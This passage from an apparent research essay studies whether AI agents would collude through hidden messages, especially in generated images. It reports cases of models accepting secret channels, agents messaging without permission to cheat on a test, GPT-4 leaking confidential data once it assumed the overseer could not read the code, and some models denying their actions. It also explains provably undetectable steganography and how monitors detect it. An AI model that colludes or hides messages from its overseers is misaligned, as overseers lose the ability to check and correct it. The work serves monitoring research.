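Premise 4 is that two models would have reason to use a shared code. In most of the experiments so far, researchers supplied the reason. Kezin and colleagues asked Fable for hidden messages, and Dineen and colleagues gave a pair of agents a point whenever the receiver worked out the secret. Whether agents would hide messages during ordinary work depends on what they gain by it. The definition of collusion also matters, because two agents can develop a code that nobody else understands and use it harmlessly.

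### What counts as collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* defines collusion as "cooperative behavior that is undesired" (2026), but this doesn't specify whose wishes count. A more exact definition for deployed systems is that AI systems collude when they coordinate in a way that benefits them or raises their score on a task, and that goes against the wishes of those who deploy them.

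Collusion is successful but unwanted cooperation between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists it separately from conflict and from miscoordination, in which agents want to work together but get in each other's way. Two agents that independently make the same mistake are not colluding, because they haven't coordinated.

The definition does not require secrecy. Two pricing agents could use plain English, in a log that nobody reads, to agree to keep prices high. Motwani and colleagues reserve the term "secret collusion" for agents that collude through hidden, innocent-looking channels.

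Researchers have turned the idea into formulas in two main ways. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, use a definition by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, that compares the agents' rewards. Suppose that a group of agents changes its behaviour, so that the whole system goes from π to π′. If *U* is an agent's expected reward, the group colludes when

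*U*(π′) > *U*(π) for each agent in the group, and

*U*(π′) < *U*(π) for each agent outside it.

This works well for games, where the victims are other players. It can miss two agents that leak a customer's data, because no other agent loses anything.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, start from the deployer's objective instead. Let *F* be the score of the whole team on the task it is supposed to do, *x*\* the result when all agents work normally, and *x* the result when some of them form a coalition. The coalition is collusive if it costs the team at least a chosen amount Δ:

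*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*) ≥ Δ

Two agents can lower the team's score just by being bad at their job. The researchers therefore also checked whether coalition members did better than the other agents, and had a language model rate their messages for signs of collusion.

### Shorthand, permission and requests

Agents that often work together may shorten their messages for convenience. Suppose two agents produce a company's catalogue. One draws the pictures and starts putting a thin blue border around those it has checked and a grey one around the rest. The other learns what the colours mean. This saves them a written message for every picture, but an auditor who doesn't know the code can no longer tell which pictures the first agent checked.

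If the company has no rule about how its agents communicate, the borders are only an efficient shorthand. But if it told them to keep all communication readable, the borders meet the definition of collusion, even though the hidden content is harmless. Calling this collusion seems right, because the company wanted to be able to check the agents' work and now can't.

Telling the agents that the auditor now knows what the colours mean can help show whether the secrecy matters to them. Agents that only wanted to save time lose nothing and can keep using the code. If they switch to a new one, they probably had a use for the secrecy. This test doesn't require knowing the agents' intentions, but agents that recognise it as a test could keep using the coloured borders and hide their secrets elsewhere.

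OpenAI trains its frontier models to exchange information through a collaboration tool, and doesn't consider communication between agents harmful in itself. The same exchange would be unauthorised if the agents set up their own channel for it. But a private channel doesn't prove collusion, because agents can also use one to help the whole team. In one example from Nakamura and colleagues, an agent used a secret channel to tell another which task it was taking, so that they would not both do the same work.

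Hiding a message because a user asked for it, as Fable did in its drawings, isn't collusion either. The case is less clear when the user and the deployer want different things. Motwani and colleagues gave GPT-4 confidential information about a company with instructions not to share it, then had a user ask for investment advice. GPT-4 refused until it had some knowledge in common with the user that could serve as a code and that it assumed the overseer lacked. It then passed on the information.

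Motwani and colleagues call this collusion between a model and a human. Their study was a qualitative case study of an exchange that the user started, so it doesn't measure how often this happens and provides little evidence about what two models would do by themselves. It does suggest that GPT-4's refusal depended partly on whether it expected the overseer to notice.

### Measuring how much a message hides

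Whether a message is hidden can be answered more precisely than whether hiding it is wrong. Classical definitions compare a suspicious message with normal ones. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this comparison is circular for language models, because nobody has a collection of their reasoning known to contain nothing hidden.

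One approach defines steganography by its effect on decisions, on the grounds that a hidden message is useful only if it changes what the receiver does. Under this definition, a message is steganographic to the extent that it improves the intended receiver's decisions more than the monitor's. The monitor is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

Let *U*(*X*) be the best average score that a reader can achieve on some task from public information *X* alone, and *U*(*X*, *Z*) the best score when it also sees the message *Z*. The reader's gain from the message is

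*I* = *U*(*X*, *Z*) − *U*(*X*)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' gains:

gap = *I*(receiver) − *I*(monitor)

Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is the share of the useful information that the monitor misses:

normalised gap = 1 − *I*(monitor) ÷ *I*(receiver)

The flag game by Carmeli and colleagues can serve as an example. A reader who guesses among ten flags is right 10% of the time. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time with the sender's dictionary, a gain of 88 percentage points, and 53% of the time as an unsuspecting overseer, a gain of 43:

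88 − 43 = 45 points, and 45 ÷ 88 ≈ 0.51

So the overseer missed about half of the useful information. If it had expected a code and scored 71%, its gain would have been 61 points and the normalised gap only 0.31. The same messages are less steganographic when the monitor is better. The normalised gap for the incident updates by GPT-5.6 Sol is about 0.98, if a receiver without the history of earlier rounds stands in for the monitor.

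Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that tracked a series of coin flips. They trained one version to reason in ordinary words, another to use two codewords for heads and tails, and a third to use four. The four-codeword version's accuracy rose by 52 points when it was given its own written reasoning. The same text raised the two-codeword version's accuracy by 37 points, a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for the version trained to reason in ordinary words.

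Another test used a code that anyone can read. A model was trained to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, which it was not supposed to mention. A model without this training predicted the loan decisions from the summaries as accurately as one with it, at 88%. The tone carried information, but the monitor could use that information too, so the gap was not positive.

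The monitor must be about as capable as the receiver. When the researchers used a much smaller model as the monitor and left most of the text readable, the gap fell below zero, because the weaker model needed the help more. An auditor using such a weak monitor could miss real hiding.

The auditor also has to choose the right task. In one test, a cipher scrambled words but left numbers intact. The gap was near zero when the readers were asked to solve the underlying problem, and large when they were asked to spot remarks about being evaluated. Similarly, a receiver and a monitor would do equally well if asked the time of day in a picture of a skyline. An auditor who doesn't know what two agents might be hiding could easily choose the wrong task.

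Collusion and the gap can also each occur without the other. The catalogue agents' borders produce a gap whether or not the company allows them, while a price-fixing agreement in plain English produces none. An overseer who finds a gap still has to find out what the agents use the information for.

### When the reward favours hiding

Motwani and colleagues' model of incentives, in which agents gain from colluding and lose only if somebody catches them, is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that two agents score 10 for honest work and 15 if they collude, with a penalty of 8 if the overseer notices. Collusion in the open then scores 7, which is worse than honesty, but undetected collusion scores 15. If the overseer detects hidden collusion with probability *p*, the expected score is 15 − 8*p*. This is higher than 10 as long as

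*p* < 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%

A better monitor or a higher penalty can therefore remove the incentive. But if a company trains agents against a monitor that misses most hidden messages, the training will tend to favour the messages the monitor misses.

Motwani and colleagues also built the first framework for testing whether models had the abilities that secret collusion requires. It tests each ability separately, from agreeing on a code to using ciphers, and then has a sender and a receiver try to get a message past an overseer. GPT-4 succeeded in about 26% of attempts. The researchers concluded at the time that monitoring and ordinary security measures could probably contain the risk, but they found that as models got larger, their ability to hide messages improved faster than the ability of equally capable overseers to notice them.

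In those tests, the researchers asked the models to hide information. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether hiding could arise from the reward alone. According to Dineen and colleagues, the acting agents' parameters stayed fixed, while separate learner models read labelled examples of the agents' work and rewrote the agents' instructions. The agents came to hide information because doing so scored well under an overseer. Anwar and colleagues cite the result as an example of hiding that can survive paraphrasing.

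The mechanism is similar to CycleGAN's, which hid photographs in maps because its loss rewarded accurate reconstruction. A company might also improve its agents in a similar way, by keeping whichever instructions produce the best results. But the researchers designed the experiment to produce hidden messages, so it shows that a badly chosen reward can be enough to cause them, but not how often real rewards are that bad.

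OpenAI observed unauthorised communication between agents in training that was not designed to study it. When it reviewed its models' reasoning, it found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate even when the collaboration tool was switched off, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI believes the models had learned from the permitted tool that working with other agents is beneficial.

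The clearest real case of collusion occurred in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files without permission, mostly to cheat on a test, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Models that get the chance to collude

Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether models would accept a private channel when offered one in two four-player games. One was Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff and can challenge each other's bluffs. An agent could accept a channel for secret messages, or secret strategic hints, and then had to find a partner who also agreed. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

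Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The table shows how the wording of the offer affected whether five of the larger models accepted the secret channel.

| Model | Described as secret and unfair | Same, but not attributed to the game's designer | Neutral description | With ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0% |
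| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 0% |

These results probably overstate the models' willingness to collude at work. Deceiving the other players is part of Liar's Bar, and an offer from the game's designer looks like permission. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1 accepted only about half the time, although Gemini and DeepSeek accepted about as often as before.

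The neutral wording still described the tool as private and exclusive but did not say it was unfair. With this wording, both models that had always refused the tool often accepted it. This result is more worrying because an agent that discovers a hidden channel by itself will not see a warning that using it is unfair. Zeng and Rudzicz report the same pattern for newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the newer models also denied having accepted the tool when only their public report was visible.

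An agent can collude only if another agent agrees to. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret channel every time, but only 30% of its offers led to an alliance, mainly because it often chose Claude, which refused.

Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open models play the games to see how agents use the tools. In Liar's Bar, partners with a secret channel challenged other players' claims 30.7% of the time, compared with 97.6% without it, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Nearly four fifths of their messages revealed the cards they held. They didn't need to disguise their messages because nobody else could read the channel.

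Nakamura and colleagues studied cooperation instead of competition, using agents that scheduled meetings, shared out software tasks or arranged transfers of hospital patients. The researchers gave two agents in each team a secret channel, without telling them to favour themselves, and compared the results with teams that had only a public channel. The pair gained an advantage over the other agents in 11 of 19 models, and in 15 of 19 when told to maximise its own reward.

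The result for agents without such instructions is weak evidence of collusion. If the secret channel made no difference, each model would be about as likely to show a small gain as a small loss. The chance of at least 11 gains among 19 models would be 32%, compared with 1% for at least 15. A secret channel also gives the pair more room to communicate, and the researchers say they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

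The agents' messages show the same pattern. A model rated them for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Scores were at least one point higher with a secret channel than without it in only two of the 19 models tested, compared with 15 when the pair was instructed to favour itself. Some agents with these instructions planned in their messages to collude but then mostly acted normally, so a monitor that reads only messages can raise false alarms as well as miss real collusion.

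### Why agents would use pictures

Even agents with a reason to collude may have no reason to use images. They normally exchange text and often files, which are easier to write and read and can hold more. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents can also coordinate covertly without steganography. If nobody else reads their messages, they can coordinate in plain text.

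Text is also a good place to hide messages. According to the survey, agents could in theory hide several bits in each token, or word fragment, of ordinary text. At 3 bits per token, the 190 bits in Fable's row of stars would fit into about 63 tokens, a short paragraph. Real agents hide far fewer bits per token, but a paragraph is less conspicuous than an unexplained drawing of the night sky.

Agents may look for other channels once an overseer closes the easy ones, but they have reason to hide messages in pictures only if the coordination is worth more to them than the effort and risk. Suppose the coordination is worth 6 points, and the effort and risk amount to 1 point for a plain message, 3 for a message hidden in text, and 8 for one hidden in a picture. The agents start with plain messages and switch to hidden text if the overseer blocks those. If the overseer blocks hidden text too, only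 pictures remain, and using them would leave the agents 2 points worse off. Pictures would become worthwhile if the coordination were worth more than 8 points, or if better models brought the effort and risk of using pictures below 6.

The events of July 2026 support both sides. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents set up another channel after OpenAI shut down their first. Closing one channel did not stop them, but the new one also consisted of text. The objection is weakest when agents have to exchange images for their work, for example when one designs advertisements and another checks them, and the overseer examines all the text but lets the images through.

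Nobody appears to have documented AI agents using images to collude without being told to. Dellinger's remark that OpenAI's agents encoded information in images during the Hugging Face hack is correct, but the case OpenAI describes involved a single run, which used an image to retrieve data and did the decoding itself. It then sent the result to the other agents as text.

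## When a hidden message cannot be detected even in principle

Premise 5 is that a hidden signal would escape detection and survive handling. Under certain conditions, no test can tell stego images from cover images, however much computing power is available. A sender can hardly ever meet these conditions with photographs, but they are much easier to meet with generated images.

### The best that a monitor can do

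Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the monitor's task as a choice between two explanations for an image. If the sender is behaving normally, the image comes from the cover distribution *C*, which gives every possible image *x* a probability *C*(*x*). If the sender is hiding something, it comes from the stego distribution *S*. The relative entropy measures how far apart the two are:

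*D* = Σ over *x* of *C*(*x*) × log₂(*C*(*x*) ÷ *S*(*x*))

*D* is zero only if each image has the same probability under both distributions. Cachin calls a method with this property perfectly secure, because a monitor that examines the image does no better than one that guesses without seeing it.

Above zero, *D* limits how accurate a monitor can be. Let α be the share of cover images that it wrongly flags, and β the share of stego images that it misses. Then

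α × log₂(α ÷ (1 − β)) + (1 − α) × log₂((1 − α) ÷ β) ≤ *D*

For a monitor that never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the formula shrinks to β ≥ 2^(−*D*). If *D* is 0.01 bits, for example,

β ≥ 2^(−0.01) ≈ 0.993

Such a monitor misses at least 99.3% of stego images. Even a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of cover images can catch at most about 8% of stego images, only slightly more than the 5% it would catch by flagging images at random.

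Over *n* independent images, however, the relative entropy is *n* times as large, so the lower limit on β falls to 2^(−1) (50%) after 100 images and to about 0.1% after 1,000. Cachin shows that the best possible test improves at about this rate over a long series. A sender who uses the channel constantly therefore needs *D* to be zero or extremely close to it.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), proposed a weaker standard, in which the monitor has limited computing time. The monitor can sample innocent messages freely and even choose what the sender hides. It then classifies a source as either hiding messages or behaving normally. A method is secure if every such monitor classifies the source as "hiding" almost equally often in both cases.

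Hopper and colleagues proved that methods of this kind exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that any exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them. The weaker, computational standard also allows a short key to be used for many messages, whereas perfect security uses up more key material as the messages get longer.

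### Why generated images changed the position

To keep *D* at zero, a sender has to reproduce the cover distribution exactly, and nobody knows the distribution of human photographs. Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media, says in Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, "You will never have that real model." But an image generator is a program that draws from a distribution by calculating probabilities and then choosing at random. A sender who runs the generator can use an encrypted message to determine that choice instead.

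Suppose a generator produces image A with probability 1/2 and images B and C with probability 1/4 each. The sender encrypts the message into a string of bits that looks random, then picks A for 0, B for 10 and C for 11. The string 010110 becomes A, B, C, A, and the receiver turns the images back into bits and decrypts them.

A random string begins with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time and with 11 a quarter of the time. The three images therefore appear exactly as often as they would without a message, and *D* is zero. On average, each image carries

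1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits

The encryption is essential for hiding the message's existence as well as its content. If the message were unencrypted and 70% of its bits were 0, A would appear 70% of the time instead of 50%. *D* would be about 0.12 bits per image, and a monitor that kept count could notice within a few dozen images. The skylines that Claude Fable 5.1 drew probably have the same weakness. Each height stood for a letter, so the height for "e" should turn up more often than it would in an ordinary skyline.

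### Fitting a message to awkward probabilities

The example works neatly because 1/2 and 1/4 are powers of 1/2. Suppose instead that a generator yields A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the sender has one encrypted bit to send. If 0 always meant A and 1 always meant B, each image would appear 50% of the time, which is wrong. The sender can correct this by occasionally sending A for a 1:

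| Encrypted bit | Image A | Image B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The row totals match the encrypted bit, and the column totals match the generator. Mathematicians call such a table a coupling. A sender with a 1 picks A with probability 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. A receiver who gets B knows that the bit was 1, while one who gets A can be only 83% sure that it was 0.

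Other couplings have the same totals. If both rows read 30% and 20%, the images would again appear at the right frequencies, but they would tell the receiver nothing. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that a hiding method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. They also proved which couplings convey the most information. The amount is

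*I* = *H*(bits) + *H*(images) − *H*(table)

where *H* is the entropy, the average number of bits it takes to specify an outcome. The totals fix the first two terms, so the sender should choose the table with the lowest entropy. In the example, this is the table above, and the image conveys 1 + 0.97 − 1.36 = 0.61 bits. With two identical rows, the entropy of the table rises to 1.97 and the image conveys nothing.

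Finding the minimum entropy coupling for a large table is NP-hard, so in practice it takes far too long. Fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum entropy and keep the totals exact, so they reduce the payload somewhat without weakening security. A real image involves thousands of choices. The researchers' method makes a coupling for each choice in turn, and the receiver updates an estimate of the message after each one until hardly any doubt remains.

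Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested the method by sending random 80-bit strings through a language model, a speech generator and a small generator of 32-by-32-pixel images. The measured relative entropy was no larger than the computer's rounding error. The output of three earlier methods with weaker guarantees differed from normal output by many orders of magnitude more. The most thorough version of the new method also hid more bits per step than the earlier methods on all three generators. The method took about ten times as long as running the generator itself. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) criticises it as too slow for a language model's full vocabulary and notes that it makes some errors.

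### A few hundred bytes in a generated picture

Diffusion models make a picture by removing noise step by step, rather than by picking pixels one at a time from a list of probabilities. As they remove noise, they can also add a little fresh noise back. Random numbers normally determine this fresh noise, but in *Pulsar* (Jois, Beck and Kaptchuk, 2023) it also depends on the encrypted message. Pulsar hides an average of about 320 to 613 bytes per picture, in under three seconds on a laptop, without changing the distribution of the pictures.

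Even 320 bytes (2,560 bits) is ten times the payload of the PixelSeal watermark, but Pulsar gives up the watermark's robustness to be undetectable.

*Assemblage* (Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk, 2026) uses Pulsar to build a system that helps people get around internet censorship. The sender posts a generated picture in an online community where such pictures are common, and the receiver looks through the community's posts for it. A censor could stop them by blocking the whole community, but this would also cut off everyone else who uses it.

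The average payload ranged from 369 bytes for pictures of cats to 618 for churches. A text of 300 random English words, compressed to about 1,330 bytes, needed four pictures of churches or 13 of cats. Sending it with the church generator took less than 90 seconds, including the time to make two spare pictures.

Assemblage was built for people, who choose the method and exchange a key beforehand. Two AI agents could also use it if somebody gave them a method and a key.

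### Sending a message by choosing a picture

A sender can also hide a message without interfering with the generator. If the sender and receiver shared a numbered list of 1,024 pictures, the sender could convey 10 bits by pointing to one of them. The receiver normally sees only the picture that the sender picks, so the two need a rule that assigns every possible picture a number from 0 to 1,023. A secret key can determine this rule. The sender then generates pictures until one has the number that matches the message, sends it and deletes the rest.

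This is a selection channel, so every picture that arrives is unaltered output from the generator. If the numbers are equally common and the message looks random, the pictures also appear at their usual frequencies. Hopper and colleagues based their proof on a scheme of this type. The sender must be able to draw as many samples as necessary but doesn't need to know any probabilities.

To hide 10 bits, the sender has to generate 1,024 pictures on average and discard all but one, and each further bit doubles that number. At three seconds per picture, 10 bits take about 51 minutes, and 20 bits in a single picture would take more than a month. A 190-bit message, such as the one Fable hid in a row of stars, could be spread over 19 pictures, but the sender would have to generate almost 20,000 to get them. In the 2009 journal version of their paper, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that methods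 that rely only on sampling and must work for any kind of cover can't do fundamentally better. Pulsar hides far more because it controls the random choices inside the generator.

Selection matters because it works for AI agents that can only send written requests to an image tool. Such an agent can't set pixels or noise, but it can ask for several drafts and keep one. Choosing among eight drafts conveys up to 3 bits, and it is normal for a designer to ask for eight. The rule for numbering drafts could use a visible feature that ordinary compression wouldn't change, such as the direction a cat faces.

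### Which assumptions real agents meet

All of these guarantees depend on a shared key or a substitute for one, and agents that have never been in contact have neither. Copies of the same model can't use what they know from training as a key against their developer, who also has a copy of the model. Agents could have a key if a person gave them one, or if they had exchanged messages privately before monitoring began.

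*Public-Key Steganography* (2004) offers a partial solution. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's published key, but only the receiver can decrypt it. Without a shared secret, hidden messages can't be perfectly secure, but they can be computationally secure, and two parties can even use them to set up a secret key. Assemblage uses a shared key because its designers found public-key methods too inefficient for common kinds of text and images. Even with a more efficient method, the sender would have to know the receiver's public key, and both would have to use the same scheme. Separately prompted models have rarely managed to agree on a complete scheme.

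Agents also differ in how much access they have to the distribution. An agent that runs an open image generator on its own machine can see and control every random choice the generator makes. The receiver usually has to run the same generator with the same inputs, which two agents with the same software could do. An agent that uses a company's image tool gets only the finished picture, so it can't use coupling or Pulsar and has to rely on selection.

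The cover distribution describes what the agent would have sent if it had nothing to hide, so knowing the generator is not enough to make a message undetectable. If an agent normally sends the best of eight drafts but switches to sending whichever one matches its message, a monitor might notice the drop in quality, even though every draft is genuine output. The cover distribution also includes captions, timing and the number of pictures. Jois and colleagues found that online communities differ in the styles and captions they expect, so a post can look out of place even if its pixels are not suspicious.

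Cachin gives an extreme example of the same problem. Encrypted text looks exactly like random bits, so it is perfectly hidden among random bits, but no prison warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. The proof holds only for a kind of message that the monitor accepts as normal. For generated pictures, Fridrich told Quanta Magazine, "everything depends on what will be typical". The more often agents exchange such pictures for legitimate reasons, the more likely a monitor is to accept them as normal.

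Convincing pictures don't prove that a hidden message is undetectable, and Bauer and colleagues criticise earlier work on generated media for treating high output quality as evidence of security. A method that always produced the same ten beautiful landscapes would pass a quality test, but an observer could detect it by counting how often the images repeat.

Proving that a message hidden in a real photograph is undetectable requires an accurate enough model of some part of the photograph. *Look Ahead! Practical CCA-secure Steganography* (Lai, Woo and Yin, 2026) uses the random grain that a camera sensor adds to every picture. The grain gets stronger at higher ISO settings, which make the camera more sensitive to light. The method, which uses public-key encryption, takes a photo with little grain and adds noise that carries an encrypted message, so that the result matches a photo taken at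 a higher setting. An unprocessed 46-megabyte photo can hold up to about 11.5 megabytes of hidden data. However, the guarantee depends on how accurately the grain is modeled, and the method doesn't yet work for JPEG files. Agents that suddenly started exchanging unprocessed camera files could also look suspicious unless they had a good reason to do so.

The theory also assumes that the monitor sees only the finished images. A company that runs its own agents can see much more, such as the code they execute and the requests they send. If an agent generates a thousand drafts and discards them, the image tool's log records each one. Anyone who inspects the software can also see a program that replaces a generator's random numbers with an encrypted message.

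An overseer can go further and supply the random numbers. With the prompt, the generator and all the random numbers fixed, only one picture is possible, and the overseer can regenerate it to check that the agent sent the right one. The agent has no random choice in which to hide a message. For the same reason, Hopper and colleagues require cover messages to have a minimum amount of unpredictability. The agent could still hide something in its choice of prompt, so the overseer would have to check or restrict that too. The overseer can't do any of this when the pictures come from another company's agent and the overseer can't see how they were made.

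### Undetectable but not unremovable

The remaining assumption is that the image arrives unaltered. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call this a major limitation of their result, which covers only passive monitors. In tests of Assemblage, the receiver could decode files sent through six of eight online platforms, but the other two compressed the images and destroyed the messages. *ASIR* (2026), a newer method for diffusion models, is designed to recover messages weakened by image generation itself, but its developers describe a persistent trade-off between payload and robustness.

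Lai and colleagues prove their method secure against an attacker who modifies pictures and learns how the receiver decodes them. The receiver rejects any picture that somebody has changed, so the attacker learns nothing about the hidden message. The term "secure against tampering" can be misleading, though, because the message in a rejected picture is lost.

Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden who could replace every message with a new draw from the same distribution would destroy all the hidden information. For generated pictures, an overseer could do this by running the same prompt again and passing on the new picture. Perfect security makes the replacement easier to justify, because if stego images have exactly the same distribution as normal output, a new picture is on average just as good for any legitimate purpose the prompt describes.

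The swap fails when the receiver needs one particular picture, such as an advertisement that a client has already approved. The overseer can then make only small changes, and Hopper and colleagues proved that a hidden message can survive sufficiently limited changes. They acknowledge that their general scheme is impractical, and it requires the sender and receiver to know in advance what kinds of changes the overseer might make.

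## Detecting hidden messages in practice

Few hiding methods are perfectly secure in practice, so an overseer can often find hidden messages by testing the images that agents send. Success depends largely on what else the overseer has, such as the original image, the generator, the drawing's source code, or a record of what the agents did afterwards.

### Traces in the pixels

Statistical steganalysis looks for a regularity that ordinary pictures have and that a hiding method disturbs. For example, suppose a sender overwrites the last binary digit of every colour value. The values 200 and 201 differ only in that digit, so overwriting can turn one into the other but can't turn either into anything else. If 200 occurs 1,200 times in the picture and 201 occurs 800 times, an encrypted message, which has about as many zeros as ones, leaves roughly 1,000 of each. The same happens to 202 and 203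 and to every other pair. An ordinary photograph almost never has 128 evenly balanced pairs, so a program can detect the message by counting how often each value occurs.

A sender can defeat this test by randomly adding or subtracting 1 when the last digit needs to change, instead of overwriting the digit. A 200 then sometimes becomes 199, so the pairs no longer even out. The picture holds as many hidden bits as before, but the analyst has to find another regularity.

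Neural steganalysis automates this search. Researchers hide data in copies of thousands of cover images and train a classifier to tell the copies from the originals. The classifier can detect combinations of traces that no analyst has thought of, but only traces left by the hiding methods in its training data. This is why the detector trained on five HiDDeN encoders failed on a sixth.

An overseer who knows which program the agents use can run it to make training images. If an agent invents its own method, the overseer has no examples to train on.

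Hidden messages are harder still to detect in generated images. *No Prompt, No Leaks* (2026) compared several hiding methods using 2,000 pairs of images, with covers from the same generator. The output of HiNet and ISN, which alter a finished picture, was easier to detect than that of methods that build the message in during generation. Altering a finished picture disturbs its statistics, and the other methods skip that step. However, the detectors analysed only pixels, and the message may leave traces elsewhere.

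### How to read a detector's score

Ge-Wang and colleagues tested seven detectors on their own channel, which shifts numbers in a picture's latent. The detectors represented monitors with four levels of access. According to *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, monitors with access only to the pixels reached an AUC of 0.61, while those that could compare the picture with a reference image reached 1.00.

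AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of stego images a detector catches against the share of cover images it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen stego image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen cover image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC of 0.61 means that the stego image gets the higher score in 61% of random pairs of one stego image and one cover image.

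A real monitor has to judge each image on its own rather than compare a cover image with a stego image, so it chooses a threshold and flags every image that scores above it. If the scores of cover and stego images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.61 catches less than 3% of stego images when it wrongly flags 1% of cover images.

Scores don't always follow such curves, so a detector with a higher AUC can be less useful. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) compared detectors of secret collusion in written discussions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector with an AUC of 0.78 caught 6% of the attempts, while one with an AUC of 0.67 caught 25%. *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* therefore recommends reporting how much a detector catches at a stated false-alarm rate and specifying what the monitor can see.

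### A hundred messages in a million images

Even a good detector can be impractical when messages are rare. Suppose a company's agents exchange a million images a day, 100 of which carry a message. A detector catches 90% of the messages and wrongly flags 1% of the other images:

100 × 0.90 = 90 messages found

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged images carry a message. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, the day's 10,089 flags take about 840 hours.

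For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one cover image in 11,000. Researchers can't measure such a low rate with a few thousand test images, because even a single false alarm in a test with 2,000 covers is a rate of one in 2,000.

A second detector helps if it makes mistakes on different images than the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would leave about 181 flagged images, 81 of which contain messages. But two detectors that look for unusual texture will tend to make the same mistakes.

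The overseer can also count flags for each sender. If all 100 messages come from one agent that sends 1,000 images a day, the detector flags about 99 of that agent's images, compared with about 10 for an honest agent. An agent that hides one message a day would not stand out.

### Comparing a picture with its original

A monitor that has the original image can subtract it from the picture the agent sent. Anything the agent changed remains, so the monitor doesn't need to know what ordinary pictures look like. Detection of Ge-Wang and colleagues' channel was poor without such a reference and near-perfect with one. In their poster for *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, they conclude that the change to the latent itself makes very little difference to whether a monitor discovers the channel.

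When agents forward or edit existing pictures, an overseer can often keep a copy of each file before an agent receives it and compare that copy with the agent's output. But legitimate edits also change pictures. Brightening a product photo alters nearly every pixel, so the overseer would have to repeat the edit on its own copy and look for differences between the two results.

A newly generated picture has no original to compare it with, although an overseer who has recorded the prompt and all the random numbers can generate the picture again for comparison. Comparing pictures with their originals also misses a message that the sender conveys by choosing which of several unaltered pictures to forward, because the forwarded picture is identical to its original.

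### Tests inside the generator

Even without an original for comparison, a monitor can convert the picture back into the numbers the generator made it from. Ge-Wang and colleagues conclude in *Round-Trip Latent Geometry in Diffusion VAEs Enables Covert Channels* that monitors need to examine these internal representations to detect channels like theirs.

*Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (Levecque, Noirault and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test. Stable Diffusion starts each picture from 16,384 random numbers. If these are the coordinates of a point, the point's distance from zero is about √16,384, or 128, but varies slightly from picture to picture.

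The researchers tested a method by Hu and colleagues that replaces the random numbers in a picture's starting point with a message. It turns each of 16,384 bits into +1 or −1, then uses a secret key to mix them by a rotation, which doesn't change the starting point's distance from zero. That distance is the square root of the sum of the squares. Since each square is 1, the distance is exactly 128 for every message. It varies among ordinary pictures, so the monitor can check for stego pictures without the key by measuring it.

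The monitor has to estimate the starting numbers by running the generator backwards, which adds errors that nearly hide the difference. In the experiment, the variance of the distance was 5.50 for cover images and 4.91 for stego images. The monitor can therefore learn almost nothing from a single image, but the evidence adds up over many images from the same sender.

The table shows the average of the false-alarm rate and the missed-message rate. Guessing would give an average of 50%. In each group, either all the pictures carried a message or none did. Using 50 steps instead of 20 made the backward estimate more accurate.

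| Steps | Error with one picture | Error with 10 pictures together | Error with 100 pictures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.4% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| 50 | 46.4% | 40.9% | 30.0% |

The two variances imply that, with 20 steps, a monitor would need roughly 2,000 pictures per sender to catch 90% of guilty senders while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

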